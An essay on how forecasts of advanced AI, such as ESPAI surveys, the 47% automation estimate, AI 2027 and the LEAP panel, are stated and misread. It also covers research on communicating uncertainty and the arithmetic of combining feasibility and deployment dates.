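All these data come from AI that does part of a job while a person does the rest. In the equation for software releases, AI that only writes code leaves H at 1, and releases rise by 30%. A system that could also test, review and decide what to build would raise H as well. If H rose to 2.8 along with C, releases would rise by the full 180%. Today's modest gains are therefore a poor guide to what AI that can do whole jobs would achieve, and nobody has yet observed such a system at work in ordinary firms.

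Projecting fast growth in chatbot use onto systems that do whole jobs would be just as wrong, because replacing a department needs a decision from senior management, and perhaps the consent of a regulator or a union. Today's data on how long firms take to make such decisions probably does carry over. If a bank needs nine months to approve a coding assistant, it is unlikely to approve an AI loan officer in less time.

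To measure the lag directly, researchers would have to follow particular kinds of work and record both dates for each. They would test a system on a firm's past cases and have judges grade its results mixed with the staff's, without knowing which were which. The feasibility date would be when the system matched the staff at a lower total cost, including checking and corrections. The researchers would then record every month what share of new cases the system finished with no person involved, and why people handled the others. A license that forbids using the system would count toward the lag, but the system's errors would not.

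AI companies could serve as a baseline. OpenAI's agents already handle most of the monitoring tasks its researchers give them, in a setting with almost no friction. Many other companies that train models can buy similar agents. If they handed over as much of their monitoring as OpenAI has within a year of getting agents that performed as well on their own systems, friction would look minor for this kind of work, but if they took five years, it would look large. The same comparison could then be made for invoices, insurance claims and contracts as AI becomes able to handle each.

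## How dated forecasts are misread

Most people learn about forecasts of advanced AI from headlines and short articles, which can easily leave out what the date refers to, how probable the forecast is, or who made it. Some misreadings start with the forecasters, who may describe their results loosely or choose a memorable title.

### Press reports of the ESPAI surveys

In 2023, the researchers surveyed for ESPAI gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Neither question covered adoption.

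PYMNTS's headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives only the date when advanced AI becomes possible, and omits the probability. The chance reaches 50% in 2047, but the researchers also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so in their view such machines "could arrive" by then too. "Human-level" is also too weak, because a machine that only equaled people at every task would not meet the survey's definition.

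The article itself gives the 50% and uses the word "feasible". It also reports the 2116 date, but presents it as evidence of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". Both questions were about feasibility, so the survey contains no evidence of such a lag. Someone who trusted this explanation would conclude that AI researchers expect society to have about 70 years to adapt, though they had expressed no view on that.

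Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, reported a 50% probability that an artificial general intelligence "capable of beating humans at any cognitive task will arrive by 2047". The probability matches the survey's, but the survey question covered every task, including physical ones. AI Impacts would presumably have got an earlier date if it had asked about cognitive tasks alone. Campanella also leaves out the cost requirement and the date for occupations, 2116. With both dates, readers would at least have seen that changing the question moved the answer by 69 years, and would probably have trusted either date less.

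PYMNTS also did not say when the survey was taken. The respondents had answered in the fall of 2023, but PYMNTS cited other reports from 2025 and wrote that the researchers had released the results "this month", the month a journal published them. By the time the article appeared, AI Impacts had collected, but not yet published, the next set of answers, which moved the 2047 date to 2042.

A news article can include these distinctions. VentureBeat defined both milestones, gave the 10% and 50% dates for each, and stated the assumption that science continues undisrupted. It wrote that occupations would become "fully automatable", which leaves open whether anyone will automate them. It also reported the researchers' warning that the answers depend on how the questions are framed.

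Even a headline could include most of this: "AI researchers give even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, and every job by 2116". The first paragraph could add that the researchers answered in 2023 and that nobody asked them when firms would use such machines.

### The 47% of American jobs

In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. It became one of the most quoted figures in the debate about automation, and people often cited it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

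Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each one, given enough data, and marked it 1 if so and 0 if not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these marks from nine features of an occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or negotiation it requires. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%, and 47% of American workers were in such occupations.

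The 47% is therefore a share of workers, and the risk is the chance that machines could do the work of their occupation. Suppose 47 out of 100 workers are in occupations that each have a 90% chance of being automatable. On average, machines could do the jobs of about 42 of them. How many of those 42 will lose their jobs depends on their employers' decisions, which the model leaves out.

The paper contains no firm date either. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated, and they left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and political resistance. Because it omits these factors, the estimate doesn't even give a feasibility date in the sense used here.

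*MIT Technology Review* reported the work the same month, using an early figure, and told readers that 45% of America's occupations would be automated within the next 20 years. The article changed "potentially automatable" to "automated" and presented a loose guess about timing as a deadline. It also replaced the share of employment with the share of occupations. The two can differ greatly because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand.

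Frey and Osborne wrote in *Automation and the Future of Work*, a 2018 article for the Oxford Martin School, that people had often taken their estimates to imply an employment apocalypse, which they had neither intended nor suggested. They said they had shown only that the potential scope of automation was vast. They gave the example of 1900, when about 40% of Americans worked in agriculture. A similar study then might have produced a similar figure, and those jobs did mostly disappear, but over many decades and while other kinds of work grew.

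The misreading also makes the estimate look refuted when it isn't. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in late 2024 than in September 2013. This counts against predictions of mass job losses but shows very little about what machines can do. A proper test would be to check whether equipment can now do the work of the occupations that the model rated above 70%.

A better reason to doubt the 47% is a 2016 study by the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, which put the share of automatable US jobs at 9%. They looked at the tasks that individual workers do, which vary a lot within an occupation. Both figures estimate what machines could do, so the two studies disagree about the technology, not about how fast employers will adopt it.

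A fair one-sentence summary of the 2013 result is that nearly half of American workers are in occupations that machines could probably do at some point, perhaps within 20 years, though the researchers did not estimate how many workers employers will replace.

### The dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* covers both when advanced AI becomes possible and when it is widely used. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the story passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, and most of the economy is automated by about 2029. The deployment lag is thus only a year or two.

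Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing and publicity, explained in the same post that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story. They kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with perhaps a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

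The group has since published dates for several feasibility milestones. The Automated Coder, which replaced the earlier "superhuman coder" milestone, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) normally comes later, followed by Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the group uses as its definition of AGI. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

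The table covers Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two forecasters with the fullest records. A dash means the group's posts and the press reports discussed here give no comparable figure.

| Published | Milestone | Kind of date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes the human level, as in the story | Mode | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median | – | 2030 |
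| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | Median | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Median | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Model output at median settings | – | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | Model output at median settings | – | July 2034 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
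| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | Median | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Median | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Median, if nobody deliberately slows development | 2027 | 2027 |

(The group said in April 2026 only that its AGI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, so the AGI dates for that month come from subtraction. Lifland's 2030 for SAR is the median he held before the November update.)

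#### The delay reported in January 2026

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The *Irish Examiner* ran *The Guardian*'s story under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and its opening says he has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". In Japan, 一色 (2026) put the delay at about four years, with automated coding moving from 2027 to May 2031 and superintelligence following in July 2034.

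The two dates are not comparable, although the subtraction is correct. The first was Kokotajlo's most likely year, and the second was the default output of a new model on the AI Futures Project's website, which used Lifland's settings at the time. The group listed both mix-ups in its reply to the press coverage. On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's forecast changed less. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years.

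The model's default output came from setting every input to its median value and running the model once. This is not a median in the usual sense, and it can give a quite different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Suppose a forecast has four steps, each with a 70% chance of taking six months and a 30% chance of taking 18 months. The median for each step is six months, so a single run at median settings gives two years. But the chance that all four steps are fast is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance of exactly one slow step is 41%, so three years is both the median total and the most likely one.

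The same arithmetic applies when someone writes a scenario by choosing the most likely next event at each step. In this example, the writer again arrives at two years, a year before the most likely date. "Our most likely scenario" and "the most likely year" can therefore differ, even when both come from the same person.

The headlines reported a real change, but most of it had happened before January. Kokotajlo had given the end of 2029 in August 2025 and 2030 in November, so the January figure added only about half a year. The Independent quoted a post he wrote on X, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", as his explanation of the new model, but the AI Futures Project dates the post to November, before the model came out. The post also shows that he had not originally expected AGI in 2027.

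Only some retellings kept the distinction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the *Guardian* article, kept this sentence and described 2027 as the team's "most likely" estimate, noting that some members gave later dates. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), another Romanian summary, kept only Kokotajlo's remark that things were going more slowly than in the scenario. Its headline said that the expert had changed his mind.

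The model had changed more than its makers' views. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new version puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The old model's two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete. In January, his median for the similar Automated Coder was early 2032, so his own view had moved by less than two years.

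一色 attributed the revision mainly to limits on electricity, data centers and chips, but the group attributed much of it to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding is fully automated. He did tell readers that the model's dates were representative values, not predictions of a particular month.

Some headlines also attached the date to the wrong event. *Inc.* wrote that an expert had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". The scenario has one ending in which a hostile AI could attack people as early as 2030, and another with no such attack. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", though according to Antena 3 the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity.

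The AI Futures Project shares some of the responsibility. A title with a year in it invites people to treat that year as the forecast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published alongside the story, gave different forecasters' medians for the arrival of the superhuman coder as 2028, 2030 and 2033, and two of their ranges ran past 2050. Far fewer people will have read those figures than the title. The group acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the story's foreword. In an August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland still said one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode.

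A newspaper could have avoided most of the confusion by writing, "Kokotajlo now gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, compared with 2028 when he published *AI 2027*."

#### The two moves back

The April 2026 change was a real change of mind about one milestone, the Automated Coder. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for it about a year and a half earlier. METR's time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and the two forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of about one year, down from three. A threefold difference is about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so at four months per doubling this judgment alone brings the date forward by roughly six months.

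Anyone who compared his January date for AGI (December 2030) with his April date for the Automated Coder (mid-2028) would have thought his forecast had moved two and a half years earlier. About a year of that difference is the expected gap between the two milestones.

Observer (2026) was still reporting a delay in April. It wrote that the team had pushed the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, but did not say whose range this was or what probability it carried. It also called 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment". It based the delay partly on the team's finding that events were moving at about two-thirds of the story's pace. That pace alone implies only a modest delay, since an event two years away in the story would take about three years (2 ÷ 0.65). On that basis, the team calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if the pace held.

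In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. They shortened much more in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In less than three months, Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo's moved from the end of 2028 to 2027. Both had changed their minds about the same milestone and the same kind of date.

The November 2026 post makes a much stronger forecast than the one from April 2025, although its title, which puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", suggests a return to the earlier forecast. In the 2025 forecast, 2027 was the most likely single year, and Alexander put the chance of events moving as fast as the story at about one in five. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered SAR more likely than not in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Neither the title nor Kokotajlo's announcement,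 as thezvi quotes it, includes that condition.

Readers soon simplified the new forecast too. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 and sums it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". A forecaster who gives a 35% chance thinks TED-AI will probably not arrive by then, so the summary fits only the upper part of the range.

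Tadepalli also distinguishes between the milestones. METR studied the automation of AI research. Many people who expect slow progress accept that this automation may come soon, but doubt that an automated AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field, partly because data from other fields is hard to collect. They could make their date for SAR several years earlier without changing their date for TED-AI. A headline about "AI timelines" getting shorter would not show which date had changed.

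### A share of the panel reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of mistake in its first report from the LEAP panel, and corrected it in November 2025. The panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, similar to those in Karger and colleagues' survey. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

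The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, and the average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* instead told readers that experts saw just a 23% chance that the rapid progress promised by tech leaders would come about. Gizmodo had good reason to trust the number, since it came from the institute.

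An election shows the difference. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. A forecast of the vote share doesn't determine the chance of victory, because that also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. In the same way, three panelists who all expect an average share of 23% can have very different views about the rapid scenario:

| Panelist | What the panelist expects in 2030 | Average share | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
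|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% of the panel will certainly choose it | 23% | 0% |
| B | A 20% chance that 95% choose it, and an 80% chance that 5% do | 23% | 20% |
| C | A 45% chance that 51% choose it, and a 55% chance that nobody does | 23% | 45% |

Panelist A is sure that a majority will reject the rapid scenario, while panelist C thinks it has almost an even chance of winning a majority. The average share equals the probability only if the panelist expects everyone to choose the same scenario in 2030. A divided panel seems much more likely, because AI could easily match one part of a scenario but not another.

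The averages in the table also apply only if panelists weighed all the possible outcomes. A panelist in B's position who named only the most likely share would answer 5%, even with a 20% chance that nearly everybody chooses "rapid". Nobody can recover the probabilities from the published shares without knowing how the panelists arrived at their answers.

A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed this problem. The commenter also noticed that the report omitted that panelists would choose the scenario that best matched reality. If AI outcompeted every software engineer but cured no cancers, the rapid scenario might still be the closest of the three. So even if that scenario did have a 23% chance of being the best match, there would not be a 23% chance that everything in its description happens. The pseudonymous blogger titotal agreed with the criticism and published a full explanation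 of the error.

The institute accepted the point and changed both the report and its announcement. The new text says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is clumsier than "a 23% chance", but it describes what the panelists forecast.

The correction doesn't fix everything in the Gizmodo article. The tech leaders it quotes, including Dario Amodei, mostly gave dates well before 2030, so a forecast for the end of 2030 would be a poor measure of how likely experts thought those dates were. One expert also explained that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". This argument is at least partly about deployment, so some panelists may have forecast a low share for the rapid scenario because they expected slow adoption, even if they thought the technology would be ready.

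Later questions avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities. Karger and colleagues asked directly for the chance of each scenario. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI concerns an event that will either happen or not, so a journalist can report the experts' 80% as a probability.

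## How to state two uncertain dates

Forecasters who want to prevent such misreadings disagree about how to state a date. Some give a single year, while others give a wide range, a detailed story, or a list of signs that would change their minds. Psychologists have run experiments on parts of the problem, mostly with climate forecasts and official statistics, and one team has tested dates for AI on the American public. Simple arithmetic also limits what anyone can truthfully say about two uncertain dates in one short sentence.

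### Years, ranges, stories and signs

A single year, usually the median, is the easiest form to remember and compare. When Eli Lifland changed his mind in November 2026, anyone could see by how much, because he had earlier given a median for the same milestone. If he had said only "between 2027 and 2060", he could have moved his central estimate by several years without changing the range he stated.

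Toby Ord argues against giving a single date in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). If a forecaster says "four years", he writes, almost everyone will understand something like three to five. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they take it as a median. If the year passes without the event, people may dismiss the forecaster, and perhaps everyone with similar views.

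Ord's main example is the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo held at the time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

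Ord would rather give a wide range. Well-informed people still disagree about the date, he argues, and nobody has good grounds to assume that everyone else is wrong. Most of these people also hold wide ranges themselves, which overlap a great deal even where their medians are far apart. Ord's own median for "transformative AI" is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to 100. (By this he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.)

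A range that wide reflects the real uncertainty, but a school or a tax authority can't work out what to do from it. Ord expects many government ministers to respond by believing whichever date in the range they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Other officials may wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

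Ord recommends preparing for early and late dates at once. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AI comes early. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early dates has special advantages, though he still wanted a balance. How much effort each date deserves depends on how likely it is, so people need to know how much of the probability lies near each end of the range, as well as the range itself.

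A story such as *AI 2027* can show what a date can't, such as who would have the AI first and what they might do with it before most firms had adopted it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, makes a good case for using forecasts this way. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The report recommends that governments likewise plan for AI futures that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, instead of arguing about exact probabilities.

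Every added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Readers may also take the story's year as its prediction, as many did with 2027.

RAND's report also recommends conditional forecasts, such as how the date would move if investment fell or governments reached an agreement. Officials who hear only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether anything they do would change it. The report suggests deciding in advance which signs should make planners reconsider. For example, they should question any assumption that the date is late once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it has largely automated more than half of AI research.

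RAND would base safety and security measures on what AI can do, and changes to workforce policy on observed effects such as job losses. The feasibility date therefore matters most for security, and the deployment date for retraining. But signs may come too late. By the time AI completes software projects of several weeks, developers may already have used it to build a stronger system.

### How people read probability words

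Forecasters who use any of these forms still have to choose between words and numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed set of phrases, in which "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested how well people understand these phrases. They asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and give their best estimate of the probability each was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

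One group got no help, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two others saw a range of numbers next to every phrase. The table below shows the share of people in the first two groups whose whole range, from lowest to highest value, fell within the IPCC's definition.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | No help | Definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
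| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% failed it. But people's best estimates were often wrong too, and the errors were always toward 50%.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, more than 11,000 people took part, and the vast majority interpreted "very likely" as around 70%. When the sentences included numbers as well as words, people interpreted the most extreme phrases correctly about twice as often.

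AI forecasters also use vague words for probabilities. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, which some readers will take to mean 55% and others 90%. Adding the probability in parentheses would prevent this.

Small chances need careful wording. In one experiment in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, participants saw a graph of sea-level rise according to several climate models. When asked which rise was "unlikely", most picked one outside the models' range. They did this much less often when asked about "a small probability". If a newspaper writes that AI is "unlikely" to be ready by 2028, some readers will probably think the forecasters have ruled it out, so "a 10% chance by 2028" is safer.

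### Whether a range costs trust

Experts and journalists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and in another on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty about the figure and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

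Across the four online experiments, the numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small effect, while the sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The range made almost no difference to trust in the people behind the figure (0.03), and the sentence made a small difference (0.21).

The BBC experiment used a live news article from October 2019. The 1,531 participants saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. People who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain than people who saw only 3.9%. But trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was about the same across all three groups.

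The third online experiment is the most useful for stating a date because it compared several formats. A range on its own significantly lowered trust in the figure, but a central figure followed by the same range did not. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, even on how certain people thought the figure was. This supports giving a median and a range together, though it comes from a single experiment on unemployment.

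Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* and found much the same. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

All these results concern present facts that somebody could in principle have counted. They may not hold for forecasts, because, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. Most of the ranges were also narrow. If a forecaster says that AI could arrive next year or after 2050, the public may well conclude that he or she has no idea. Ord considers "no idea" a fairly good summary of such a forecast, and a much better one than "four years".

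### "When, not if"

A climate forecaster can name a year and give a range of temperatures, or name a temperature and give a range of years. *When, not if* (Ballard and Lewandowsky, 2015) compared the two. For example, one group read that the world would warm by between 1.6 and 2.4°C by 2065, and the other that it would warm by at least 2°C sometime between 2054 and 2083. People who read about a definite outcome at an uncertain time considered the threat more serious and were more supportive of government action.

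The study was small, with 189 people left after excluding 45 who had failed simple attention checks. It also had no control group, and the introduction in the "by 2065" version was more than twice as long as the one in the other version.

Ballard and Lewandowsky later joined other researchers in two attempts to confirm the result, and both failed. In *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*, Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019) report that the wording made no significant difference to how certain or how concerned 513 American adults were. The same was true of the 111 who passed every attention check. It also made no difference whether the forecast was for around 2035 or for the 2060s and 2070s. The second study used forecasts about disease and again found no effect. So there is no good evidence that "when, not if" persuades people.

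For AI, the "when, not if" style would also be misleading. Ballard and Lewandowsky could treat a 2°C rise as certain for the purposes of their experiment, but AI may never reach a given level. The experts on the LEAP panel, for instance, gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. In the "when, not if" style, this would become "AI will surpass professionals between 2039 and 2065". For a forecaster who holds those views, the chance of this is only 0.8 × (75% − 25%), or 40%.

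AI also differs from the climate in that there is no agreed way to measure when it has arrived. Thermometers can show that the world has warmed by 2°C. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but once in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. A forecast therefore needs a threshold that people can still check when they are close to it.

The IPCC's fixed phrases also come from a single organization with a published scale. AI forecasts come from surveys, small groups and company heads with a commercial interest. These forecasts can change by years within a few months, as Lifland's did, so their source and date matter more.

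University of Bristol's *Uncertainty as knowledge* describes a collection of papers, co-edited by Lewandowsky and Ballard, which argues that uncertainty is a reason for more concern about the climate because it increases the risk. This argument applies to AI too. If two forecasters have the same median date for AI, the one with the wider range usually gives a higher chance that AI will arrive before anyone is ready for it.

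### An experiment with dates for AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date makes people more worried about AI. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast.

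Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three forecasts taken together raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not change which policies people wanted.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Menon and Zhang did not test that explanation. They collected the answers in March 2024, when 2026 was two years away and AI agents could do much less than they can now, so an early date might be more believable today. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result.

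The experiment suggests that a forecaster gains little by giving the public an alarming early year without its range. But it measured people's attitudes, not whether they understood the forecast. It also covered only a single date, which combined the arrival of the technology with the loss of jobs. No experiment seems to have tested whether people can distinguish a feasibility date from a deployment date when they read about both.

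### Adding two uncertain dates

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI able to do most office work will become feasible in 2028, 2034 or 2045, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, and that widespread deployment will follow three, ten or 25 years later, with the same chances. These numbers are invented, though the feasibility dates are close to Scott Alexander's for AGI. The median feasibility date is 2034 and the median deployment lag is ten years, but the median date for widespread deployment is not necessarily their sum, 2044.

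To check this, we need all nine combinations. If the lag is independent of the feasibility date, the chance of each combination is the chance of the date multiplied by the chance of the lag. For example, 2028 with a lag of three years has a chance of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

| Feasibility date | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 (9%) | 2038 (12%) | 2053 (9%) |
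| 2034 | 2037 (12%) | 2044 (16%) | 2059 (12%) |
| 2045 | 2048 (9%) | 2055 (12%) | 2070 (9%) |

The dates run from 2031 to 2070. Adding up the chances in order of date gives 49% by 2044 and 58% by 2048, so the median is 2048.

In this example 2044 misses by only one percentage point, but the same tendency generally appears when both forecasts are skewed towards late dates. Feasibility could come six years before its median or 11 years after it, and the lag could be seven years shorter than its median or 15 years longer, so a late surprise adds more years than an early one removes. Unlike medians, averages can be added. The average feasibility date is mid-2035 and the average lag is 12.4 years, so the average deployment date is close to the end of 2047.

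The feasibility date and the lag may not be independent, however. If early feasibility always goes with the longest lag, and late feasibility with the shortest, only three combinations remain: 2028 + 25 = 2053, 2034 + 10 = 2044 and 2045 + 3 = 2048. The forecaster is as uncertain as before about feasibility and the lag, but the range of deployment dates shrinks from 39 years to nine. If early feasibility instead goes with the shortest lag, and late feasibility with the longest, the possible dates are 2031, 2044 and 2070.

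| | Median | Range | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2048 | 2031–2070 | 33% | 58% | 91% |
| Early feasibility, longest lag | 2048 | 2044–2053 | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Early feasibility, shortest lag | 2044 | 2031–2070 | 30% | 70% | 70% |

The range is the same in the top and bottom rows, but the extreme dates are much more likely in the bottom one. The chance that deployment takes until 2070 is 9% if the dates are independent and 30% if early feasibility goes with a short lag. A range is therefore not enough without probabilities for some of the dates in it.

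If advanced AI becomes possible early, we have good reason to expect a long lag before it is widely used. If the technology were ready in 2028, firms would still have contracts with human suppliers, courts would not have decided who is liable for its mistakes, and there might be too few chips to run it. If it were ready only in 2045, firms would have had 17 more years to reorganize around weaker systems, which might already do much of the work.

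If advanced AI arrives early, the lag before wide use could also plausibly be short. AI might arrive early by speeding up its own development. Much stronger systems might then follow soon, and Astral Codex Ten argues that superintelligent AI would be very good at organizing its own adoption. AI might arrive late because chips are scarce or because it still learns poorly on the job, and either problem would also slow adoption. Strict government regulation could delay both dates.

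Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of work. If advanced AI becomes possible early, the lag before it is widely used is more likely to be long in medicine, because there will be less time beforehand to start on trials and changes in the law. The lag is more likely to be short in routine office work, where better AI could install itself. Forecasters should therefore say which kind of work they mean and whether they think the two dates are connected.

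The example still leaves out the possibility that AI never gets this far. A forecaster who gives that a 20% chance has to multiply every probability by 0.8. The chance of widespread deployment then falls to 39% by 2044 and 46% by 2048, and first passes half in 2053, at 54%. This moves the median from the intuitive answer of 2044 to 2053, although the dates and lags are unchanged.

### A procedure

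These considerations lead to five steps. Experiments support only some of them.

1. Name the milestone and the threshold for each date. Say what work AI must be able to do, how well and at what cost, and how much of it AI must actually do for deployment to count as widespread. This step rests on judgment. AI Impacts' surveys show that a change of wording can move forecasters' own answers by decades, but not that a precise definition helps the public.

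2. Give each date its own central year and range, with a number for every probability. The experiments on IPCC phrases support using numbers, and the experiments on official statistics support a central figure with a range. Nobody has tested either on forecasts of AI, and giving the two dates separate ranges is a matter of judgment.

3. State the chance that it never happens, and any conditions. The reason for this step is arithmetic, since the median can move by years when a forecaster leaves "never" out. The sea-level experiment gives some support for writing "a 20% chance" instead of "unlikely".

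4. Say whose forecast it is and when they made it. This is judgment, based on how quickly forecasts of AI go out of date and how many of the people who make them have a financial interest.

5. Say what would change the forecast, separately for each date. RAND's report recommends fixing such signs in advance, but this too is judgment.

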